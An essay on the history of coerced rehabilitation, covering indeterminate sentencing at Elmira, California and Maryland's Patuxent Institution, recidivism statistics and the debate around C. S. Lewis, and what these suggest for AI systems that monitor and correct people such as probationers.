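# Lessons from coerced rehabilitation for AI systems that correct human behaviour

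## What coerced rehabilitation is and which AI systems resemble it

Coerced rehabilitation means making people go through treatment, training or supervision intended to reform them, and penalising or confining those who refuse. Prisons, mental hospitals and probation services have all done it. In the United States it was regarded as the enlightened position from 1870 through the 1960s, according to *The Rehabilitation of Punishment* in National Affairs. The legal scholar Francis Allen used the term "rehabilitative ideal" for the view behind it, that measures against offenders should be therapeutic, serving both their welfare and society's safety.

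Software now does some of this work. Parole boards consult computed scores of how likely a prisoner is to reoffend, and probation services supervise people through their phones. A corrective AI system is one that judges a person's conduct and triggers or imposes consequences meant to improve that person. How much we can learn about such systems from prisons and hospitals depends on how similar they are, and judging that requires some background on the older institutions.

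### Punishment, treatment and prevention

A state can lock the same person in the same room for different reasons, one of which is punishment. *Legal Punishment* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2001) defines punishment as a burden that an authority deliberately imposes on a supposed offender for a supposed crime, and that also expresses condemnation. Taxes don't fit this definition because they aren't meant to be burdensome, and a parking ticket fits it only partly because it is meant as a burden but expresses little condemnation.

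Treatment aims to improve the person who receives it. It may hurt, but a doctor would switch to a painless drug that worked equally well. Prevention restricts a person because of what they might do later. In *Kansas v. Hendricks* (1997), the US Supreme Court upheld the confinement of dangerous sex offenders, treating it as non-punitive and tying its open-ended length to the person's mental abnormality.

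Civil commitment is confinement that a state orders as treatment or protection rather than as punishment for a crime. According to an estimate in the US Supreme Court's *Jackson v. Indiana* (1972), American mental hospitals had about 800,000 patients in 1961, 90% of whom were there involuntarily.

These purposes overlap in practice because punishment can aim at reform. The philosopher H. L. A. Hart separated the question of why a society should punish at all from the questions of whom it may punish and how much. Someone can therefore believe that prisons exist to reform people and still hold that the seriousness of the crime should determine the length of the stay. In its strongest form, the rehabilitative ideal also made reform the basis for deciding how much to punish.

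### One burglar, two sentences

Daniel, an invented offender aged 23, breaks into a closed shop and steals $400 to buy alcohol. If a judge gives him a fixed sentence of two years, he knows on his first day when he will leave. He can insult the counsellors and skip the alcohol programme, and he will still leave on that date.

Under an indeterminate sentence, a person's release depends on officials later judging them reformed or safe. Suppose the judge instead sends Daniel to prison for between one and fifteen years. After twelve months he meets the parole board, the panel that decides on early release. He hasn't finished the alcohol programme, and a psychologist has written that he plays down his offence, so the board tells him to come back next year. By then he has finished the programme, but he has also been in a fight in the canteen. In his fifth year he is still in prison over $400, though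 every official has followed the rules. A large part of the appeal of indeterminate sentences was that they also allowed earlier release. If Daniel had impressed the board at the first meeting, he could have gone home a year earlier than under the fixed sentence.

Most real sentences fall between these two. *Indeterminate Confinement* (Dershowitz, 1974) described a continuum of arrangements under which an administrative agency in effect sets the sentence while the prisoner is serving it. The Robina Institute's *How Does Prison Release Indeterminacy Affect Prison Population Size?* (2022) found some indeterminacy in every American state, even those with nominally fixed terms, because prison officials can move a release date by granting credit for good behaviour. One measure of indeterminacy, used in the institute's *Prison-Release Discretion and Prison Population Size State Reports*, is the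 gap between a prisoner's first and last possible release dates, which for Daniel is fourteen years.

### Why the purpose has to be known

Discretion is an official's or a system's freedom to choose among outcomes without a binding rule. The judge used discretion once, in open court, to give Daniel two years. The board uses it every year to decide whether he has changed, and there is no agreed test for that. If Daniel is in prison as punishment for burglary, he can object that the canteen fight is irrelevant. But if the purpose is to cure him or protect the public, almost any fact about him becomes relevant, which gives the board more discretion.

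Proportionality requires that the burden imposed on a person be limited by the seriousness of what he did. People will disagree about the ceiling for a $400 burglary, but there is one. Treatment has no such ceiling, because the amount of chemotherapy a patient gets doesn't depend on what he deserves. Doctors instead weigh burden against benefit, and *Beneficent Intelligence* (London and Heidari, 2023) applies that test to AI. In its model, overriding a competent adult for his own good is justified only if, among other conditions, the burdens do not outweigh the risks of his missing the benefit. This does set a limit, but a much looser one for Daniel, because it doesn't depend on his offence, and anyone who values sobriety highly enough could justify five years.

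In *Jackson* the Supreme Court also required the nature and duration of a commitment to bear "some reasonable relation" to its purpose. Indiana had confined a man for three and a half years because he was unfit to stand trial, though the record showed he would probably never become fit. The Court ruled that the state had to start ordinary commitment proceedings or release him. A court can apply this rule only if someone has stated the purpose of the confinement.

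Due process means the protections the state owes people before taking their liberty or property, such as notice, a hearing, access to the evidence and appeal. For parolees facing a return to prison, the US Supreme Court listed the minimum in *Morrissey v. Brewer* (1972): written notice of the alleged violations, disclosure of the evidence, a chance to speak and call witnesses, normally a right to cross-examine, a neutral panel, and written reasons. How much a hearing helps depends on the claim being contested. Daniel can answer a burglary charge with an alibi, but he can hardly answer the charge that he lacks insight, because denying it looks like further lack of insight. He also cannot disprove a prediction about his life after release while he is still in prison.

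States have also used benign labels for confinement to justify weaker procedural safeguards. In *McNeil v. Director, Patuxent Institution* (1972), the US Supreme Court accepted that weaker safeguards may be appropriate for a short confinement with a limited purpose, but said that the length of the confinement then "must be strictly limited".

### From an offer to force

Officials who want Daniel in the alcohol programme can offer him a place in the Tuesday group and attach no consequences to his answer. They can add a reward for joining, such as a better cell, or threaten him with a worse outcome if he refuses. They can also use force, which, unlike the other methods, doesn't require him to agree. For a drug treatment, that might mean holding him down and injecting him.

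*Coerced treatment* is treatment a person accepts or undergoes because refusal brings a penalty, longer confinement or force. *Providing substance use disorder treatment in correctional settings*, a review of research on addiction care for prisoners, found that writers used "coerced", "compulsory" and "mandated" as synonyms, even though prisoners may want the treatment they are ordered to take.

It can be hard to tell a reward from a threat. *When Treatment Pressures Become Coercive*, a paper on psychiatric wards, describes the standard method, from the philosopher Alan Wertheimer, which compares what happens if a person refuses with how they ought to be treated anyway. If a nurse tells a voluntary patient who has a right to leave the hospital that he can't go unless he takes his medication, that is a threat. If a court has committed him for six weeks and he has been granted leave on condition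 that he takes the medication, the same words are an offer, because refusing doesn't deprive him of anything he was owed. On Wertheimer's account, a threat coerces only when it leaves no reasonable alternative, so a cashier who hands over the day's takings because someone threatened to steal her sandwich can't claim she was coerced.

This applies to the board that tells Daniel he can go home once he finishes the programme. In year three, that is a threat if the right term for his burglary is two years, and a generous reward if it is fifteen. An indeterminate sentence never settles which term is right, so the board can present every release as a favour.

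Philosophers disagree about whether a reward can coerce. *Coercion and the Neurocorrective Offer* examines the dispute through one example, the offer of early release to prisoners who accept drugs or other interventions that act on the brain. Wertheimer and Franklin Miller argue that offers don't coerce, because an offer adds an option and takes none away. Critics reply that nobody facing years in prison chooses freely. By that reasoning, surgeons couldn't accept consent from a patient with a deadly illness, who also has only bad options, yet they rightly do. A better version of the critics' argument is that other people deliberately restricted the prisoner's choices, while the patient's were restricted by illness. The chapter doesn't settle whether this difference makes the prisoner's consent invalid.

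In *When is coercive methadone therapy justified?* (2018), D'Hotman, Pugh and Douglas defend offering offenders methadone, a heroin substitute, in return for a shorter prison term. They doubt that the offer is coercive in a way that undermines consent, but argue that it would be justified even if it were. Their reason is that the state already imprisons offenders without their consent, partly to prevent further crimes, and methadone serves that purpose with less harm. This is persuasive as a comparison with prison, but it depends on the prison term being justified in the first place, which is in doubt for Daniel in year five.

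A proposal can be coercive even if nobody utters a threat. *When Treatment Pressures Become Coercive* concludes that a proposal coerces when the recipient has a justified belief that refusing will make him worse off, whatever the speaker intends. In a story the paper borrows, a notorious mobster asks a grocer for cheap apples and means no harm, but the grocer sells because he reasonably believes that refusing would be dangerous. Hospital patients often have grounds for such beliefs. In a London study that the paper cites, two-thirds of those admitted voluntarily were unsure whether they were free to leave.

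Prisoners whose release depends on a parole board are in a position much like the grocer's. For *One a Day Keeps the Prison Away*, Lievesley, Swaby and colleagues (2024) interviewed all ten men at one English prison who were taking testosterone-lowering drugs to control their sexual arousal. The treatment is officially voluntary, and its possible side effects include breast growth, bone loss and liver damage. One man was serving an indeterminate sentence for public protection, so he could be released only once the parole board was satisfied that the public no longer needed him confined. "I had no choice," he said. Another wanted "to look good on the parole". Several believed that taking the drug would be a condition of their release, although official guidance does not allow such a condition.

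All ten also had their own reasons for wanting to change, so they were not simply victims of pressure. Ten interviews can't show how common the problem is, but they do show that a consent form and a sincere official policy are not enough to make a treatment voluntary.

### Four features of a comparable AI system

An AI system is comparable with coerced rehabilitation to the extent that it has four features:

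1. It judges a person's conduct to be faulty.
2. It acts partly for that person's own good.
3. It can impose a cost, either directly or by alerting someone who can.
4. It, or its operator, decides when the correction is complete.

The requirement about the person's own good excludes speed cameras. It also excludes what London and Heidari call exploitation, where the system steers someone for another party's gain. The requirement about completion matters most for the history because it separates Daniel's two sentences.

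Anyone who relies on the analogy between coerced rehabilitation and AI systems has to show how strong it is in the case at hand. Most of the historical evidence comes from institutions that locked people up for years, which an app can't do by itself. An app may apply its rule more evenly than a parole board does, and it can monitor far more people than any board could interview. Some of the old failures may therefore be less serious in AI systems, and others may be worse.

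A chatbot that only gives advice does not meet the test for coerced rehabilitation. Daniel, now free, describes his evenings to it, and it replies that he is drinking too much and should find a support group. It has judged his conduct for his benefit, but he can close the window without penalty, and nobody decides when he is finished. If a court required him to use the chatbot and reviewed the transcripts, the same software would meet the test.

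A parole score partly resembles coerced rehabilitation. It comes from a risk assessment tool, a checklist or statistical model that estimates how likely a person is to reoffend or cause harm. The consequences can be severe, since the parole board decides whether to release Daniel and may keep him in prison for another year because of a high score. The score is based partly on his past conduct. The resemblance is weaker in motive, because officials who use a score only to protect the public don't claim to be helping him. It is closer when they use the same score to assign treatment.

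Discussing scores also requires some statistical terms. A false positive is a person flagged as dangerous, at risk or non-compliant who is not. If Daniel is one, and the board keeps him in because of the score, he can never prove it wrong. Recidivism is reoffending after release. Researchers count it by rearrest, reconviction or return to prison, and each measure gives a different rate. A selection effect is a difference in outcomes caused by who was chosen for a group rather than by what was done to them. A board that releases only the most promising graduates of an alcohol programme will see low recidivism among them even if the programme is useless.

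An app that reports relapses to a probation officer meets all the criteria for coerced rehabilitation. Suppose the app detects that Daniel has been drinking and alerts his officer. It has judged his conduct, and its stated aim is his recovery. The officer can tighten his conditions or start the process of sending him back to prison, and the monitoring continues until the officer or the court is satisfied.

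Existing products fit this description to different degrees. In a pilot that the UK government announced in September 2025, people on probation answer questions about their behaviour on their own phones, and a worrying answer triggers an instant alert to the Probation Service. AI plays a modest part in the pilot. *Check-In with your probation officer*, the Ministry of Justice's official record of the service, describes the AI as helping to verify identity. A Purdue University project described by the National Institute of Justice, the US Justice Department's research agency, is closer to Daniel's app. Its planned devices would use AI to give early warning of risky behaviour and would include tools to curb it.

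## The indeterminate sentence from Elmira to Patuxent, 1870–1977

In October 1870, American prison officials and reformers met in Cincinnati for the first congress of the National Prison Association. They resolved that a prison should keep a person until he could show that he had reformed, rather than for a fixed term. They drew an analogy with medicine. A hospital doesn't set a patient's discharge date on the day he arrives, because nobody knows how long the cure will take. If crime can also be cured, a judge who fixes a term at the trial is guessing. Reid (1976) argues in *A Rebuttal to the Attack on the Indeterminate Sentence* that a fixed term may force a prison to release someone who is still dangerous or keep someone who has already recovered.

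On this view, the people who watch a prisoner every day should decide when he leaves. One proposal that Reid quotes would have ended the criminal court's work at the verdict and passed the offender to a tribunal of a psychiatrist, a psychologist, a sociologist or anthropologist, an educator and a judge. The same reasoning could also keep some people in prison for life. An 1899 article in the *Yale Law Journal* urged society to hold its enemy "until he ceases to be its enemy". Because the crime matters only as a symptom, the argument gives no reason to make the sentence proportionate to it.

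An indeterminate sentence depends on recognising when a prisoner has been cured. A doctor can check whether a fever has gone without relying on the patient's word, but the reformers had no comparable way to check whether a burglar was cured.

### Marks and beatings at Elmira

The penal reformer Alexander Maconochie had already proposed replacing a term of years with a quantity of labour, counted in marks that a prisoner earned through good conduct, frugality and industry. Zebulon Brockway, a prison superintendent who spoke at the Cincinnati congress, used a version of this system at Elmira Reformatory in New York, which he ran from its opening in 1876 until 1900. An 1877 law let judges send young first-time felons there without fixing a term, although the legal maximum for the offence still capped their stay.

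A new inmate started in the middle of three grades. Each month he could earn up to nine marks, three each for conduct, work and school. About six months of good marks moved him to the top grade, and another six made him eligible for parole, which the reformatory's managers could grant or refuse. Bad marks sent him to the lowest grade and delayed his release.

An inmate could track his progress by counting his marks, which Daniel cannot do with his "insight". But the marks measured obedience and output inside a reformatory, and Brockway used them as evidence of how a man would behave outside it. The staff who awarded them also controlled the release date, so a quarrel with an instructor could delay an inmate's release by months.

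In 1893 and 1894 the New York State Board of Charities investigated reports of brutality at Elmira. It found that Brockway had beaten inmates with a heavy leather strap, and it condemned the punishments as cruel and excessive. Brockway admitted using the strap, but he called it spanking and defended it as part of the treatment. A second inquiry, appointed by the governor, cleared him, and he kept his post for another six years. His contemporaries agreed that the beatings had happened but disagreed about whether they were abuse. Brockway's defence comes naturally to anyone who takes the medical comparison literally, because if bad marks are a symptom, a beating can be seen as a stronger dose of the treatment.

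### Why officials welcomed the new powers

The indeterminate sentence spread despite the scandal. By 1922, according to a count that Reid cites, thirty-seven states had some form of indefinite sentence and forty-four had parole. The historian David Rothman, in *Conscience and Convenience* (1980), attributed this success to the interests of the people who ran the system. Reformers acted from conscience, but wardens gained power over every inmate who wanted to go home, and parole boards gained wide discretion that almost nobody reviewed. Boards could also use early release to relieve crowded prisons. Officials therefore had reasons to defend the indeterminate sentence even when the treatment that justified it was thin or missing.

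California built the largest version. In 1944 it created the Adult Authority, a board appointed by the governor, and gave it the power to set prison terms. A judge sentenced a man to the range set by statute, such as one to fifteen years for a burglary like Daniel's. His term was legally the maximum until the board set a shorter one. If he then got into a fight or broke a parole condition, the board could restore the maximum.

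No statute listed what a prisoner had to prove, but in practice he needed a clean disciplinary record, a plan for life outside and a history of taking part in programmes. The board also looked for signs of remorse and insight. Follis's *Discipline Unbound*, which deals mainly with Maryland, reports that the prisons offered plenty of programmes, including group counselling and "biblio-therapy". Prisoners learned to attend whichever programmes the board seemed to want.

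George Jackson, later famous for his prison letters, received a sentence of one year to life for a $70 robbery at a petrol station. He had served about nine years when prosecutors charged him with killing a guard in 1970. Under this system, the parole board could treat every entry in his bad disciplinary record as a reason to keep him in prison for the robbery. California replaced the system with mostly fixed terms in 1976.

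### Maryland removes the maximum

Unlike Elmira and California, Maryland set no legal maximum, and Reid gives it as an example of the "pure" indeterminate sentence, which legislatures rarely adopted. The idea there grew out of a 1931 case in which Judge Joseph Ulman sentenced to death a young man who had murdered a milkman during a robbery. Seven psychiatrists had found the man legally sane but a danger to others, and Maryland had nowhere to keep such people permanently. Ulman called the decision "a confession of social and legal failure" and asked for an institution that would hold them until they were cured, or for life. Patuxent Institution's *Maryland's Defective Delinquent Statute* (1973) begins its history of the law with this case.

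The legislature passed the law in 1951, and Patuxent opened in January 1955. The law applied to "defective delinquents", people whose persistent antisocial or criminal behaviour showed a propensity toward crime, and whose intellectual deficiency or "emotional unbalance" made them an actual danger to society. The drafters put the protection of society first and humane treatment second. They expected many of these people to stay until they died, and justified this by the need to protect "the defective himself and society" rather than by the person's guilt.

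The law covered many offenders besides murderers. According to the Commission to Study and Re-Evaluate Patuxent Institution (1961), a state inquiry, a person became eligible for examination after one felony conviction or two convictions for any offences that carried imprisonment. Of the men referred by courts between 1955 and 1959, 59% had most recently committed a property offence, and their average sentence was four and a half years. Maryland's highest court upheld the commitment of a man with a record of larcenies and housebreaking but no crimes against the person. Rappeport, a psychiatrist who sat on Patuxent's boards, wrote in *Patuxent Revisited*, his defence of the institution, that courts in later years largely stopped committing people who had only stolen.

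### Who diagnosed and who decided

A judge could order an examination at the request of the prosecutor, the prison authorities or the defence, or on his own initiative. A physician, a psychiatrist and a psychologist then examined the man at Patuxent. If they considered him a defective delinquent, the court that had convicted him held a hearing, with a jury if he wanted one. The state paid for his lawyer and an independent psychiatrist, and he could see Patuxent's records and call witnesses.

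These were substantial protections, but Maryland's courts classed the hearing as civil, so the state had to show only that its case was more likely true than not, even though the man could be confined for life. Follis found that the state usually relied on one witness from Patuxent and one written report. In James Palmer's case, the report collected ten years of opinions from several experts, and his lawyer could cross-examine only one of them. A man's denials could also count against him. Patuxent's notes on Edward McNeil, who had two convictions for assault, repeatedly recorded that he "denies" or "insisted". They went back as far as the time he took some milk and cookies from a school cafeteria.

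By September 1972 the staff had fully evaluated 1,894 men and recommended 1,163 for commitment, and the courts had committed 976 of those. The racial breakdown that Patuxent Institution published implies that courts rejected the recommendation for about 19% of the white men and 11% of the other men. These figures aren't adjusted for offence or record, so they can't establish bias.

One jury asked the judge how long a man named Breeding, who had an eighteen-month sentence for larceny, would stay at Patuxent. When they heard it might be for life, the jurors found that he was not a defective delinquent. Patuxent's director, Harold Boslow, had testified that Breeding would commit a serious crime within six months of release. Less than two months after coming home, Breeding strangled a young pregnant woman. The 1961 Commission rightly cited the case as a tragic example of an accurate diagnosis.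 But people learn of such cases only because someone let the man go. Nobody could list the harmless men Patuxent had kept, because those men, like Daniel, couldn't disprove a prediction while they were locked up. Officials who see only one kind of mistake have a strong reason to lock up more people, and Rappeport conceded that overprediction by the staff was "quite probable".

Once the court had committed a man, an Institutional Board of Review looked at his case every year and could grant leave, work release and parole. In 1973 four of its seven members were Patuxent's own director, who chaired it, and his associate directors. Only the court could release a man completely, and he could ask it to do so after two years and then every three years. At these hearings the burden of proof moved from the state, which had needed to show that he was clearly a danger, to the inmate, who had to show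 that society would be reasonably safe without his confinement. Rappeport praised this as excellent drafting, but it required the inmate to prove a prediction about himself against the opinion of the only people who had observed him for years.

The law was also convenient for other officials, much as Rothman's account would predict. According to Rappeport, some judges gave short sentences to men they considered dangerous, expecting Patuxent to hold them longer. This let the judges avoid the complaints that a long sentence would have brought. Prison managers tried to use Patuxent as a "dumping ground" for rioters, and at times referred men just before their sentences ran out. Patuxent eventually restricted both practices.

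### Four tiers

Patuxent offered far more treatment than an ordinary prison, so if the indeterminate sentence failed there, lack of money is a poor explanation. In 1961 Maryland's four other institutions held about 5,400 people and had no full-time psychiatrist. By 1972 Patuxent had 380 staff positions for 494 inmates and spent $9,532 a year on each inmate, about twice the average for the state's prisons. Over 95% of committed men were in psychotherapy, mostly in weekly groups, and about 70% took classes.

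The daily regime resembled Elmira's. Inmates moved up through four tiers. They needed thirty days of acceptable behaviour and participation to leave the first, ninety days to leave the second and six months to leave the third. Follis describes newcomers alone in nine-by-six-foot cells, without books, letters or visits. Men on the top tier had unlocked doors and a pool table, and held picnics with their families on the lawn. Staff arranged the building so that men on the third tier could see into the fourth.

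Staff called these privileges "positive reinforcers." The "negative reinforcers" were dark, filthy cells where some men spent months, and prisoners also reported beatings and denial of food. Until inmates sued in the early 1970s, Patuxent apparently had no written disciplinary code to limit how staff punished them.

Inmates and courts also treated the tiers as a test of progress. This conflicted with Patuxent's theory that treatment should build internal control rather than mere obedience. The 1961 Commission rejected a proposal to postpone the decision on a man's status until his sentence ended, because it feared that he would put on "external conformance" for the court. But a tier system that leads to release gives him the same reason to perform every day. In *Indeterminate Sentence and the Right to Treatment* (1981), Patuxent inmates who spoke to Prettyman described "treatment games" and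 cynicism about therapy. They hated having no fixed release date, even those serving as long as twenty-five years who expected Patuxent to release them much sooner.

Rappeport accepted that the sentence was coercive and thought it had to be. In his experience, men who act out their problems on other people don't seek therapy, so the institution had to tell them to examine themselves or perhaps stay for life. He compared this with employers who push alcoholic workers into treatment. But an employer can threaten only the worker's job, and the worker can leave. Patuxent's own board came to doubt the method. In 1964 it proposed replacing the indeterminate sentence with terms of up to thirty years. The state commission that took up the idea noted that about half of the men diagnosed as defective delinquents had original sentences under five years. The commission wrote that the possibility of lifelong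 confinement caused resentment among these men that "inhibits such treatment".

### What happened to men who refused examination

A man who expected to lose his release date if he was diagnosed had an obvious reason not to talk to the staff, since what he said might become evidence for committing him indefinitely. The law required Patuxent to report to the court within six months, but the staff wouldn't write a report without an interview, and there was no hearing without a report. A man who refused to talk stayed on the lowest tier, untreated, while his sentence ran out.

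A man named Musgrove was sentenced to up to eighteen months for breaking into a storehouse. He obeyed the rules at Patuxent but politely refused every examination. After his sentence had expired, allowing for good behaviour, a county judge released him and remarked that cooperating wasn't necessarily in such a man's interest. The appeal court couldn't undo the release, but it held that Patuxent could indefinitely keep people who refused to be examined, even after their sentences ended. Another man, McNeil, also refused, and spent about six years there on a five-year sentence before the US Supreme Court ordered his release in 1972.

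That ruling stopped Patuxent from holding undiagnosed men past the end of their sentences, so the staff began to diagnose them without interviews. Fifty men had jointly refused examination, and Patuxent declared thirty-four of them defective delinquents from their files alone. Boslow had once testified that such a diagnosis would be "non-valid, superficial and unethical and impossible". At a later hearing, Follis reports, he called one a good opinion and "the best that we can offer under the circumstances", and the man diagnosed lost his case. Courts held two other men in contempt for refusing examination and kept them in prison after their five-year sentences had expired.

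Each of these steps had a reason. Patuxent couldn't properly assess a man who stayed silent, and releasing every silent man would have emptied the building. The institution responded by lowering its standard of evidence, which suggests that it valued keeping custody more than accurate diagnosis.

### The 7% claim

Patuxent defended itself with recidivism figures. Its 1973 report followed the 638 men whom courts had committed between 1955 and 1964, and counted any new conviction after release as recidivism. It included only men who could have been at liberty for at least three years. The comparison group was 156 men whom the courts had not committed, although the staff had wanted them to.

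| How the man left | Men | With a new conviction |
|---|---|---|
| Courts declined to commit him, against staff advice | 156 | 81% |
| Court released him from confinement, against staff advice | 186 | 45% |
| Court released him against staff advice, after he had experienced leave, work release or parole | 100 | 39% |
| Court released him on staff advice, after three years on parole | 135 | 7% |

Patuxent Institution called the 7% rate by far the lowest anyone had reported and compared it with a national rate of 65%. It interpreted the table as showing that more treatment produced less crime. The 81% in the top row came from a separate study by the psychiatrist Emory Hodges, so that row doesn't have the same follow-up as the others.

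The report also used the cohort to answer the fear of lifelong confinement. Only 22 of the 638 men, or 3%, had never received any kind of release by September 1972. Rappeport similarly put the average stay at four years, followed by three on parole, and noted that most violent criminals had longer sentences than that. But many of the early inmates were thieves. Courts also deserve much of the credit for the 3%. Of the 472 men who had left Patuxent's control completely, courts had freed 337 over the Board of Review's objections, including 189 who had never had even conditional release.

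The dosage reading has a more basic fault, which an example shows. Suppose that, whatever anyone does, 100 of 200 men will reoffend and the other 100 won't. The treatment has no effect, but the staff classify 80% of each group correctly. They release 80 men who won't reoffend and, by mistake, 20 who will. They want to keep the other 100, of whom 80 would reoffend and 20 would not.

Even if treatment does nothing, the men whom staff choose to release could reoffend at a rate of 20%, while 80% of the rest reoffend when a court frees them against staff advice. An honest observer would see a fourfold difference between "treated" and "untreated" men that is entirely a selection effect. Any organisation that decides who has recovered and then publishes the success rate of the people it chose will have this problem, and so will an AI system that does the same.

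Patuxent's procedure widened the gap further. Its Board of Review required three successful years on parole before recommending complete release. Suppose that half of the 20 bad risks in the example fail during those years and return to the institution. The institution leaves them out of its reported results, which now cover 90 men, including 10 reoffenders. The reported rate is 11%, even though the treatment still does nothing.

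The same report has enough figures to estimate how much this could have mattered. Besides the 135 men with full release, 74 from the cohort were on parole in September 1972, and 67 were back at Patuxent for violating the conditions of their release. The 7% figure left out those 67 men. Adding them to the ten men with new convictions gives 77 failures among 276 men, or 28%. That isn't a corrected recidivism rate, because a man could break a condition without committing a crime.

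Patuxent Institution anticipated part of the objection. It picked out 58 men from the successful group who had spent at least six years in the community, the later years without supervision, and found a recidivism rate of 12%. That is still low, and the longest sentence any of them had received was three years, for shoplifting. But all 58 had also passed the parole test, so the result may only confirm that a man who stays out of trouble for three years will probably continue to do so.

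Selection alone may not explain the whole table. Men whom courts released against advice after some years at Patuxent reoffended much less often than men whom courts never committed, whose reoffending rate was 81%. Treatment could be the reason, but the released men were also several years older when they left, and judges had presumably picked the better prospects among those who applied. Patuxent also admitted that its follow-up of court-released men relied on incomplete FBI reports, which would make their results look better than they were.

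Those releases also provide a rare test of the staff's predictions about men they wanted to keep. Of the 186 whom courts freed straight from confinement, 83 had new convictions and 103 did not. Not all of the 103 were strictly false positives, because the staff often told courts that a man had improved and merely remained a risk, and some crimes will have gone undetected. But following the staff's advice would have meant holding 103 men who apparently stayed out of trouble to stop 83 who were convicted again. Whether that is acceptable depends on how likely a crime has to be before the state may confine someone to prevent it. The law never specified a probability, and by Rappeport's account no court did either.

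The recidivism figures were also Patuxent's reason for overruling its inmates. From what the men told them, the staff believed almost all would leave at once if they had the choice. Patuxent Institution argued that leaving was "not in the patient's own best interest", since he ran a high risk of returning to prison for longer than the treatment would have taken. That is a serious argument for holding him if treatment caused the low recidivism rate. But if the low rate came from selection, he would have gained little from staying, and his judgement was better than the institution's.

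### The later evaluations

By the mid-1970s, civil libertarians who objected to the indeterminate sentence had joined fiscal conservatives who objected to the cost. Maryland's lower house voted for repeal in 1976, but the senate waited for an evaluation that the governor had commissioned from an outside firm, the Contract Research Corporation. The firm projected that 69% of men who had spent time at Patuxent would return to prison, against 72% of men from the ordinary prisons. It also concluded that nobody could reliably predict dangerousness, and that Patuxent had greatly overpredicted it. As Follis points out, this was a problem for the indeterminate sentence, because staff who can't tell whether a man is dangerous can't tell when he has stopped being dangerous. The legislature abolished the defective delinquent category and its indeterminate sentence in 1977.

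Researchers kept arguing about the numbers. In June of that year, one issue of a journal of psychiatry and law gave 56 pages to the subject. *A New Look at Recidivism Among Patuxent Inmates* (Steadman, 1977) re-examined the reoffending data, and *A Critique of the Evaluation of Patuxent Institution* (Gordon, 1977) challenged the case against Patuxent on dangerousness and recidivism.

Patuxent itself survived as a treatment prison that inmates applied to enter and could transfer out of. *Study to Evaluate Patuxent Institution* (McDonald, Rhodes and colleagues, 1990) compared samples of three groups who had entered or applied after the 1977 reform. Within three years of release, police had arrested 45% of those released from Patuxent, 37% of those who had transferred to an ordinary prison partway through, and 27% of those whom Patuxent had turned down.

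McDonald and colleagues used statistical models to adjust for differences between the groups and for the release policies of the two parole authorities, and found no evidence that Patuxent had any effect, good or bad. Patuxent had admitted the applicants most likely to reoffend, as the law intended. Someone who read the unadjusted rates the way Patuxent read its own in 1973 would therefore conclude that treatment made people worse.

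They used arrests rather than returns to prison because Patuxent's parole officers sent people back more readily than other officers did, which would have made its results look worse. Their data came from old and uneven case files, and they could not adjust for differences that the files did not record. They were "reasonably confident" that they would have detected a treatment effect, but said a controlled experiment would have made them more confident. Patuxent had called itself an experiment in treatment for more than thirty years but had never run a controlled one. Rappeport had explained in the 1970s that the staff could not tell a court that ten men were safe, just to create a comparison group, when they believed the opposite.

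## The dispute over treatment as a substitute for punishment, 1949–2020

In *The Humanitarian Theory of Punishment* (1949), the literary scholar and Christian writer C. S. Lewis attacked the kind of theory on which Maryland would base Patuxent, which opened six years later. Supporters of the theory thought it barbaric to punish a man because he deserves it, and would punish him only to deter others or to mend him. Lewis published the essay in an Australian quarterly because, as he told its readers, "I can get no hearing for it in England." Two Melbourne criminologists and an Adelaide philosopher argued back, and the dispute has continued ever since.

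Some objections to coerced treatment lose their force if a judge sets a maximum term at the start, but others would apply even to a compulsory course that lasted a week. Critics have often not separated the two kinds, so a maximum term may answer only part of a critic's argument.

### Lewis's case against the compulsory cure

Lewis began by pointing out that a thief's treatment is compulsory even if we call it a cure. He then argued that desert, meaning what a person's conduct has earned him, is the only link between punishment and justice, because we can call a sentence just or unjust only if we can ask whether the offender deserves it. If the authorities ask only whether a sentence deters or cures, then no sentence can be unjust to Daniel, the $400 burglar. He is no longer a person with rights but a patient, or what Lewis called a "case".

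Replacing punishment with treatment also changes who can judge a sentence. Anyone can have an opinion on whether five years is too much for a $400 burglary. Lewis thought this kept the law under some public control, and pointed to eighteenth-century English juries, who refused to convict when the penalties shocked them. But only a specialist can say whether a man is cured. If the public protests that a sentence is disproportionate, the specialist can reply that nobody was talking about desert, and produce statistics showing that the treatment works.

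The result is a sentence that ends only when the experts who impose it say so. *C. S. Lewis and the Humanitarian Theory of Punishment*, Babbage's history of the exchange, quotes a police chief in Lewis's novel *That Hideous Strength* who welcomes this. She complains that under the old idea of desert "you could do so much to the criminal and no more", whereas remedial treatment could go on until the people in charge declared it a success. Lewis also foresaw that a prisoner might get out by becoming "wise enough to cheat them with apparent success", much like what Patuxent's inmates later called treatment games.

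A maximum term would answer this part of his case and much of his best-known passage, which is about motive. A robber baron's cruelty may sometimes sleep and his greed may be satisfied, Lewis wrote, but people who torment us for our own good never stop, because they act "with the approval of their own conscience". This is doubtful as psychology, since a kind official may notice that a prisoner is suffering and relent, while a robber baron may not care. People who believe in desert can also punish with a clear conscience, but their own principle sets a point at which they must stop. The danger Lewis described therefore comes from combining good intentions with the lack of a stopping point, and an AI system built to improve people could have both.

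Two of Lewis's other objections don't depend on how long treatment lasts. One is that compulsory cure insults an adult by classing him with infants and domestic animals, while punishment treats him as someone who "ought to have known better". The other is that if officials may compel treatment for anything they call a disease, those with bad intentions can use it against people for their opinions. He noted that one school of psychology already regarded religion as a neurosis, so a government that found Christians inconvenient could lock them up without admitting to persecution. A maximum term would shorten that confinement but wouldn't prevent it. To prevent it, the law would have to allow forced treatment only of people who have committed a crime, and stop governments from making opinions crimes.

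### The replies from Melbourne and Adelaide

Norval Morris, a lawyer, and Donald Buckle, a psychiatrist, belonged to the new Department of Criminology at the University of Melbourne. By Babbage's account, they agreed with Lewis that a white coat or a psychology degree doesn't make anyone safe to trust with power. They wanted to keep the expert "on tap and yet not on top". Experts would answer to the courts, which would have the last word, and an offender could always go back to a judge.

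They also accused Lewis of forgetting future victims. They called crime a social disease, and pointed out that nobody hesitates to restrict the freedom of people who carry an infectious one. Quarantine is a good counterexample to the idea that only desert can justify a loss of liberty, because people in quarantine have done nothing wrong. But quarantine, unlike an indeterminate sentence, usually ends after a known period or a negative test.

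Morris and Buckle also doubted that courts actually sentenced people according to desert. Christianity Today's report of the debate quotes their examples of delinquent children, habitual criminals and people on probation, whose sentences, they argued, no civilised society bases on desert in Lewis's sense. They thought he was imagining a fixed list of penalties, which might make sense if a crime involved only one criminal and one victim, but not if it also involved everyone the criminal might harm next.

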